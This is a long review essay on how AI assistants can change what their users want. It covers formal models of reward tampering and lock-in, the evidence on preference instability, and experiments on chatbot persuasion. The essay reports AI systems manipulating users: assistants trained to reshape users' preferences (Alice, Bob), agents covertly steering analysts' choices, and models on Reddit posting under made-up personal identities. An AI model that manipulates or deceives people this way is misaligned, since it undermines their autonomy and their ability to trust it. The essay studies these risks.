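Suppose the labourer's move to the city is equally likely to be good or bad for him. If 90% of labourers approve of a good move and 30% approve of a bad one, his approval raises the chance that the move was good from 50% to 75%. If people get used to almost anything, so that 80% approve of a bad move, his approval raises the chance only to about 53%. If the two rates are equal, his approval is no evidence either way, as in the case of the technician who installs both new values and approval of them.

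The test works well for the women in Andhra Pradesh. Before the programme, they would probably not have complained about their water whether it was clean or filthy, so the lack of complaints was no evidence that it was safe. That is a reason to have the water tested, but it does not show that their way of life was bad in other respects, because uninformative approval is not evidence of harm either.

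If the assistant praised every decision Ruth made, she might well have been just as glad had her year of conversations led her to double her giving instead. Her gladness in December would then be weak evidence that cancelling the transfer was right, though that would still not entitle anyone to overrule her.

The test works less well for people with spinal cord injuries. Many of them would probably have regained some contentment after almost any lasting loss, which suggests giving their 92% little weight. But they have also learned things that the emergency staff could only imagine, such as which friendships last and what work they can still do. They adjusted and learned over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of their approval would have come anyway. Discounting their approval also would not make the staff's fears more reliable, because people who have never been paralysed tend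 to dread it and would probably do so even if life afterwards were usually good.

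## An AI assistant that changes what its user wants

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. If she has only become hungry in the meantime, she is like the smoker who made a friend promise to withhold his cigarettes.

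But suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. At the start, she would have been horrified by this outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) began the formal treatment of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where they ask whether the assistant should serve Alice's original preferences or her later ones.

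Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Most alignment methods represent what people want as a single fixed function that scores outcomes, and train the system to get high scores. Carroll and colleagues do not assume that the function is fixed.

### A model in which the user can change

Engineers often model a decision-making system as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. The system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up the scores.

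The new model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds the user's cognitive state, which is everything about her that affects how she scores events. It includes her beliefs and moods as well as her values, so it is broader than a preference. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change both the world and the cognitive state. For example, when Alice's assistant soothes her, it changes the reward function she will use to judge the assistant.

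In symbols, a DR-MDP consists of ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states s that the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the user can be in.
- A is the set of actions a open to the assistant.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the user in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the user in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

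In an ordinary decision process each event has one score, but here it has one for each cognitive state the user could be in. Alice might give a delivered burger a low score when worried and a high one when reassured. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the scores of every version of the user that could occur. The assistant then needs a further rule about which version's scores to use.

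### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. Bob originally wants never to see such material, even at times when he would believe it, but once converted he always wants to see it.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Leave Bob alone |
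|---|---|---|
| Score by the original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Score by the converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

The scores for leaving him alone come from another example in the same paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

One natural objective is real-time reward, the sum of the scores Bob gives each step at the time. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximize this sum. The original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later step at +100. Over n steps, converting him earns 100(n − 2) and leaving him alone earns 10n. After two steps these totals are 0 and 20, and after three they are 100 and 30. The system will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three steps ahead, but not if it plans only two.

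Two other objectives use one version of Bob to score every step. Initial reward uses Bob as he was at the start, and final reward uses whoever he is at the end. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Show conspiracy theories every time | Leave Bob alone every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment (real-time reward) | +100 | +30 |
| Bob at the start (initial reward) | −300 | +30 |
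| Bob at the end (final reward) | +300 | +30 |

Final reward makes the problem worse, because the original Bob's objection never counts. Even in a one-step plan, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is somewhat similar, since people rate an answer after it has had its effect.

These objectives correspond to the earlier, current and later preferences that could have authority in Ruth's case. But doing what Ruth currently asks is different from planning to maximise her satisfaction at each moment. Someone who only did what the original Bob asked would never show him a conspiracy theory. Maximising real-time reward harms Bob because the system plans ahead and changes him into someone who is easier to please.

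### Reward lock-in

Initial reward works out well for Bob only because he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. If he already were, showing him more conspiracy theories would earn +300 over three steps by his scores and leaving him alone would earn −300, so the system would keep showing them. If he happened to recover one day and asked it to stop, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term "value lock-in", which other writers use for the entrenchment of a whole society's values.

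A therapy chatbot could reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that a patient endorses when he first uses it. If its developers train it to maximise his long-term approval, as judged by his initial standards, it will probably do so even if he was about to question those patterns. Relearning his preferences every few months would not necessarily help, because by then he may still hold those views because the chatbot encouraged them.

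Initial reward can also lead an assistant to change its user. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. Initial reward leaves out those scores and uses the ambition he had before becoming a poet, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and then keeps him there. The recommendation would be the same however low his later scores were.

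Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as undesirable but grant that readers may disagree with such judgements. Derek's ambition is an ideal, like the young nobleman's socialism, and he holds it whether or not he will enjoy the result, so it seems acceptable for the assistant to encourage him to try. Endless encouragement is much harder to defend once he has tried it and wants to stop.

Under final reward, the recommended policy for Derek is stranger. The assistant would push him to write until the last step and then leave him alone, presumably so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of his whole career.

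### How far ahead the assistant plans

Converting Bob gives a higher total reward after three steps, and Carroll and colleagues prove a similar but much more general result. Their theorem concerns a user with two possible versions in a world without chance events, where one action permanently changes the first version into the second. Suppose the second version can have a higher long-run average score per step than the first can if the assistant never changes her. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her.

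The reason is that changing her causes a limited loss of satisfaction, while the gain keeps accumulating. If changing a user loses 500 points of satisfaction but leaves her 2 points a day more satisfied, the gain makes up for the loss after 250 days. Bob does not fit the theorem, because he reverts when the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem's conditions also don't depend on whether the change is bad, so both teaching someone to read and making her gullible could meet them.

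A short planning horizon can prevent some kinds of harmful influence, because a system trained to plan five steps ahead cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten. But it can also encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a click immediately but makes users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will recommend it, whereas one that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was part of YouTube's motivation for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some bad influence but adds other kinds, so no single length is safe for everything.

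### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that the user in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. Her cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end. Σ denotes the sum over all n steps. Inaction is a policy of always doing nothing.

| Objective | What the assistant should do | Motive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
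| Real-time reward | Maximise Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | It pays to turn people into versions who are easier to please |
| Final reward | Maximise Σ r(θₙ, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | Maximise Σ r(θ₀, t) | If later changes earn nothing, the assistant should have no reason to cause them | It can lock people in, or change them and leave them unhappy |
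| Natural shifts reward | Maximise Σ (average of r(θ, t), weighted by the probability of each θ at step t under inaction) | People change anyway, and using those changes avoids lock-in | It gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | This rules out influence on the user altogether | It may permit little besides inaction |
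| Myopic reward | Maximise r(θₜ, t) at the current step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | It still chooses clickbait, and it is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Maximise Σ r(θ\*, t) for one chosen θ\* | One version of the person is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ\*, and the assistant may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Choose a policy that every version scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one version without lowering another's score | The assistant should leave no version worse off | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

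Idealised preferences are one candidate for θ\*. But if the chosen version is the ambitious Derek, the assistant makes him a poet and so turns him into someone else.

Natural shifts reward is the most appealing of the objectives meant to track a person's own development. It would let the nobleman's ideals fade if they were going to fade anyway. But it scores the assistant by whatever preferences the person would have had without it. Suppose Bob's brother-in-law already sends him conspiracy videos and will convert him within a month. The converted Bob's preferences would then determine the score, and an assistant that gave Bob good reasons to doubt the videos would score badly.

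### Requiring every version to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' proposal for avoiding a choice between versions of the user. A policy is unambiguously desirable ("UD") if every possible version of the user scores it at least as high as inaction. "Pareto" adds the condition that no change could improve the policy for one version without making it worse for another. The rule lets an assistant influence its user as long as no version would prefer inaction.

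For Bob, this rule permits only inaction. The original Bob scores inaction at 30 over three steps. If the system shows him even one conspiracy theory, he scores the result at 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so he vetoes it. The converted Bob would score inaction at −300, but this doesn't change the outcome, because the rule compares every policy with inaction and so always allows inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. Where it allows only inaction, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

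The rule also gives a veto to versions of the user who need never exist. Suppose a maths tutor could put a pupil off maths for life by teaching cruelly. The pupil, once put off, would rather have had no lessons. Because this is a possible version of the pupil, the rule lets him veto good lessons too, even though a good tutor would never produce him.

Agreement between versions of a person does not guarantee decent methods either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. His assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because the original Charlie's scores count the extra water but not the anxiety he will come to feel. Carroll and colleagues call the result hard to assess, but frightening someone into better habits is a fairly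 clear case of manipulation that people object to even when they like the outcome.

This weakness affects the whole model. Bob can score being shown conspiracy theories, but he cannot directly say that he minds being changed without his knowledge, or that he would accept being changed by good arguments. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that letting users score the transitions between their cognitive states might capture autonomy better. Without such scores, the model can protect the content of a person's views, or the interests of different versions of her, more easily than it can protect how those views form.

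### Objections to the model

One possible defence of real-time reward is that if the converted Bob really gains 100 at every step, converting him does more good than harm over a long life, however distasteful it seems. This defence requires that satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that 100 measures the same amount of satisfaction for the original Bob as for the converted Bob. Pettigrew had trouble establishing the second point even for a woman considering motherhood.

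A defender could also say that if the original Bob hated the idea of conversion enough, he would give it a worse score when the horizon was longer. A score of −2,000 instead of −100 would ensure that conversion was not worthwhile over ten steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to cancel the effect, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever. Each would be misreporting his preferences to win a vote.

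Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward can also reject a policy that every version of the user considers best. Suppose a cautious woman scores jazz at 5 and pop at 4, and an excitable version of her would score jazz at 105 and pop at 104. If pop makes her excitable, playing pop twice earns 4 + 104 = 108, while playing jazz twice earns 5 + 5 = 10. The system therefore plays pop, although both versions prefer jazz, because making her excitable raises her scores.

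Several of the objectives compare the assistant's influence with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a chatbot that someone talks to every evening. It could mean refusing to answer, giving a bland answer or never having existed. In Ruth's case, if it means leaving the monthly transfer in place, her January self can veto the cancellation under ParetoUD. If it means a world without the assistant, she might have cancelled the transfer herself, or never have wanted to. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a simple system based on upvotes would do that by default, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They also say that developers should be more careful about influence when inaction is hard to define, which is sensible advice but still leaves the baseline undefined.

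The most serious difficulty in finding the right objective is that Bob's numbers also fit a case where many people would welcome the influence. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energised, and energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she gets tired again.

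Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, so any objective that uses only these must either convert Bob and nudge Diana or leave both alone. No such objective can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, even if that is the right answer. Some people will think the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes, and for them the two examples do not conflict. But it would be surprising if no pair of cases conflicted in this way, since the numbers measure only how much people like things.

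A critic could answer that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the two cases. Bob comes to hold false beliefs, whereas Diana presumably knows what exercise does. Even when she is tired and does not want to get up, Diana may also want to be someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to include everything relevant or to get it from people as scores. The argument shows that a formula will not settle the cases of Bob and Diana from satisfaction scores alone, but it does not show that there is no right answer about them.

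### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a workshop paper, builds on this model and tries to add some of what the model leaves out. Kanwal and Tran think influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable, so the aim should be to govern it. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They would instead let an assistant pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy certain constraints on how she changes.

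They also describe the user in more detail. Her preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to general values, and the model tracks her beliefs separately. It also distinguishes the action an assistant chooses from the way its designers have set up the interaction, such as how it frames options. The five constraints are:

- **Inner coherence.** The total conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a limit. For example, an assistant that helps someone earn more to support her family should not let the work crowd out the family.
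- **Reflective endorsement.** The user's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, must stay below a limit.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must stay close to what they would have become under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The assistant must not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
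- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

As an example of bounded influence, suppose a woman would want to spend 40 minutes a day reading long articles under the baseline policy. With a certain app, she wants 38 minutes after one month, 36 after two and 34 after three. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 12. If the limits are 5 for any one month and 10 in total, the app breaks both in the third month. Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as a limit on speed, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so a change of 5 minutes would meet it whether the change was sudden or gradual.

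Epistemic integrity best distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would increase his factual errors, while a nudge to exercise need not increase hers. It would also forbid Charlie's assistant from exaggerating the dangers of dehydration. It would protect Ruth less if her assistant told her nothing false but left out the best arguments for giving, since her values could change without her forming any new false beliefs.

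Reflective endorsement does little against a thorough manipulator. It relies on the preferences the user ends up with, so a converted Bob would approve, as would a Ruth whose values a technician had installed. Final reward has the same fault, although here the other constraints can compensate for it. Much of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence, which limits the amount of change, but the amount is a poor guide to whether the change is good. A good music course may change a student far more than a month of misleading advertisements would.

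The choice of baseline is again a problem. Kanwal and Tran would choose it by context, so that developers might compare a teaching system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. This is an improvement, because teachers are supposed to influence pupils more than no teaching would. They also note that comparison with non-intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path includes addiction, violence or discrimination. But whoever picks the baseline then decides how much influence is acceptable under the formula.

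They say that much is undecided, including how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and factual error, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Their paper lists things to protect and shows where each would fit in a mathematical framework, but it contains no experiments. The list improves on the eight objectives because it covers false beliefs and lost options as well as satisfaction.

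### Preferences that change without an assistant

Both models need measurements of what people want at different times. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the scores of every version of the user and how the user moves from one version to another. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues show how difficult it would be to learn this. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, then asked them again over the following days.

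Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a random order and layout to make earlier answers harder to remember. Each participant completed up to five sessions over at most two weeks. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

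On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone choosing at random would do so a little less than half the time, so these rates are substantial for a choice about who gets a kidney. People were less consistent when the features pulled in different directions and when they took more features into account. They were also less consistent when they took longer to answer, which suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation.

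The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the way people decided was changing. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and of their models. 147 people were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one. Because the groups were defined by the median, their sizes don't show how common instability is.

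AI models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one, depending on the type of model. In three of the four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training. An assistant that learned such a person's preferences once and never asked again would rely on an increasingly inaccurate description of them.

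Interpreting the changes was much harder. Participants with stable answers and those with stable models did not all change in the same way, and those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have got tired of comparing kidney patients and started taking short cuts, in which case it should probably follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone, even when recorded repeatedly, cannot show which explanation is right, and that people need to give their reasons.

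The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over a fortnight, so the study cannot show how much people's deeper values change over a year. But their answers changed this much without anyone trying to influence them, so a developer who compares Ruth's views in January and December cannot attribute the whole difference to her conversations with the assistant. This variation could also hide real influence, because an assistant that changed one answer in twenty would be hard to detect in a single person whose answers already vary by more than that.

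## Experiments in which chatbots try to change opinions

People's answers shift from week to week anyway, so researchers need a comparison group to measure a chatbot's effect on opinions. Most of the experiments described here randomly assigned participants either to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a group that did not. If the first group's opinions change more than the second's, the conversations are the likely cause.

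### What one conversation can do

Two large studies came out in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025. For the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 people talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were even larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, and the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

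Most of these voters could have warmed to Harris slightly and still voted for Trump, so an average of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of them switched sides. The comparison with advertisements also favors the chatbots a little, because people spend longer with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage, but some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds while others could chat for more than eight minutes.

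*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with tens of thousands of British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The average shift was around 10 points out of 100, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views 41% more than reading a single message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

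In the same experiments, further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect. The methods that worked did so by getting the model to put more information into the conversation, but they also made that information less accurate. A developer who optimizes a model only for persuasion should therefore expect more false claims, even without asking for them.

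### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked whether skilled people could be as persuasive as AI. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or an AI system. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

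The people who competed with the AI included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted participants' opinions more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
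|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this coaching did not improve their results by a statistically clear amount. They took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

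With shorter, slower replies, the AI made far fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This is good evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans because it provides more information, though the experiment reduced length and speed together, so it cannot show which matters more.

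In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026 and re-surveyed 2,782 of those who had discussed policies. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on them had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When donors received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so a friend or a family doctor might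 be more persuasive than the debaters were.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an attempt to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday life. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

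Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the secret arguments would have moved people by less than one point and the open conversation by nine. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the secret arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. If the groups were equal in size, each had about a thousand people, which makes an effect as small as 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

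Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into the openly persuasive conversations that work, and the secret persuasion they can impose hardly works. This is a strong objection to multiplying the effect of one paid conversation by the number of chatbot users. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, likewise note that most research in this area studies people who have to listen.

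Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were so persuasive, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be changing minds with it, and finds no evidence that they are. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, since an effect of one or two percentage points would be hard to see in an election result. Simon thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Campaigns would welcome that saving, but it would hardly transform politics. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns are trying AI text messages.

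Still, the result covers only one policy over eight weeks, and the average includes participants who seldom or never mentioned that policy. If only a tenth of participants had raised it, and the rest had not changed their views, an average shift of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among that tenth, nearly as much as the open conversation produced. Such a result would be reassuring about subjects people rarely discuss with a chatbot, but not about Ruth, who talked about money most evenings for a year.

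Secret influence can also work well when people have come to the AI for help with the very decision being influenced. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book with a search engine or a chatbot, and found that concealed steering by the chatbot changed what they chose. Anthropic got a similar result in an experiment with 50 professional analysts, described in Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. The analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme at an imaginary farming cooperative. They made four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two reasonable options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts.

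The analysts agreed with the agents 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agents had had no influence. Analysts who already had a view gave it up in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them. The researchers had deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual, and few people are attached to a way of weighting data. But the result suggests that secrecy was not the reason Kalla's chatbot had so little effect. Its users may have heard too little from it on a subject they already had opinions about.

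Even a real effect of one percentage point could matter in a close vote, because it would change the answers of 100,000 people in an electorate of ten million. The risk to any one person would still be very small. The risks to elections and to individual autonomy therefore need separate estimates, and Kalla's inference is mainly about elections.

### From opinions to values

An opinion about the minimum wage depends partly on beliefs about what a higher wage would do. The chatbots persuaded mostly by making factual claims, so they probably changed many opinions by changing beliefs, as the bed net study did with the donor in the earlier example. The experiments don't show that anyone came to care less about the poor.

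*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment on moral judgements, which are closer to values than policy opinions are. Participants talked with a chatbot about short stories in which people break moral norms, and the chatbot argued for a harsher or more lenient judgement. Their judgements moved in both directions, and the shifts were, if anything, larger two weeks later. This is surprising, because the shifts in policy opinions faded, and it would be worrying if other researchers confirmed it. But judging a stranger in a story more leniently is a much smaller change than giving up a conviction one has organised one's life around.

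People's actions do not simply follow their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But according to Hackenburg and colleagues, that research also shows that the conversations that change opinions most need not be the ones that change behaviour, and that packing in information works less well for political action. So nobody can infer from a 10-point shift on a survey whether Ruth's assistant could get her to cancel a monthly transfer.

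### Correcting conspiracy theorists and deceiving Reddit users

Even if chatbots can change many people's minds, it does not follow that they wrong them. In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported that conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, have since repeated the experiment with different groups and 2,193 American adults in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model, and rated it again. In the first of two experiments, the researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time:

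| What was different | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the AI argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| It had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| It wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| It had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated subject. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. Most participants still thought their theory was more likely true than false. The researchers measured belief only straight after the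 conversation, whereas the 2024 study had followed people for two months.

The approach may also work on new conspiracy theories. The same researchers tested a chatbot on 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could counter such beliefs while they were still emerging. The researchers instructed it to admit when there was too little information to reach a conclusion.

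Keeping the chatbot away from these people would have preserved their convictions, including the mistaken ones. Protecting the process by which they form their views requires nearly the opposite, since people cannot judge a theory well if they never hear the evidence against it. Most participants would presumably also rather know if they were wrong. Researchers in the original experiment told participants they would be talking to a neutral AI, which was not quite true. The later result suggests that disclosing the chatbot's aim would have made little difference, so hiding it is hard to justify.

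*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) was a field experiment by University of Zurich researchers on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used AI models to write comments, which they posted from undisclosed accounts. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reports that these comments were more persuasive than human ones. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the comments and describe how the AI adopted personal identities and signalled authority. The experiment became public in 2025, and after a public backlash over its ethics, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

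The users had asked other people for arguments and had not agreed to take part in research. In the experiment's defence, they did want arguments, and nobody can test secret persuasion after announcing it. Hackenburg and colleagues also left participants guessing whether they were talking to an AI, but those participants had volunteered for a study. The invented identities were worse. A commenter's claim to have lived through something is itself evidence, and here it was false. Trusting a made-up life story corrupted a user's judgement, even if he ended up with a better opinion. A user persuaded by a true statistic in one of these comments lost nothing by changing his mind, although the researchers still used him without his consent.

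### More reasons than anyone can check

The Reddit users could complain about lies, but the participants who heard 37 factual claims in about 15 minutes have a less obvious complaint, which is that they had too little time to check them. They could inspect and reject each claim, which is what makes persuasion rational, but they got a new one about every 23 seconds. If it takes two minutes to look up a claim, checking all of them would take over an hour.

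People accept many claims they can't check, such as those in textbooks or from doctors, and few people think this violates their autonomy. They rely on the source to be careful, and usually on someone else with an interest in catching its mistakes. An accurate argument is not worse because it is long. If a chatbot had 37 true and relevant reasons for someone to change her mind, a rule limiting it to 12 would keep the other 25 from her.

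That defence needs the source to be reliable, and the evidence on reliability is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought the chatbot had made things up. They also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. Being convinced was therefore poor evidence of having heard a good case, since participants would have been about as convinced by a worse case with just as many claims.

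Hackenburg and colleagues cannot yet tell why making more claims is more persuasive, but the reason matters. Each claim might add a little weight, or more claims might improve the odds of including the one argument that matters to a particular person. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims would succeed 46% of the time and 37 claims 85%. In both cases, people are at least responding to reasons. But they might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Someone who relies on that has stopped weighing the claims, and a persuader who exploits this bypasses her judgement without necessarily telling her anything false.

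I think this kind of persuasion is objectionable when whoever is responsible for it chooses claims for their effect without taking care that they are true. That is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation as negligence, and it fits developers who train models to persuade and accept the loss of accuracy. It fits the debunking conversations much less well. Halving the length of the AI's answers did not detectably reduce their effect, so an honest persuader may be able to give people time to think without losing much. Slowing down would not make a chatbot harmless, however, because people can believe a short lie as easily as a long one, and the slowed AI still changed people's opinions about as much as the coached debaters did.

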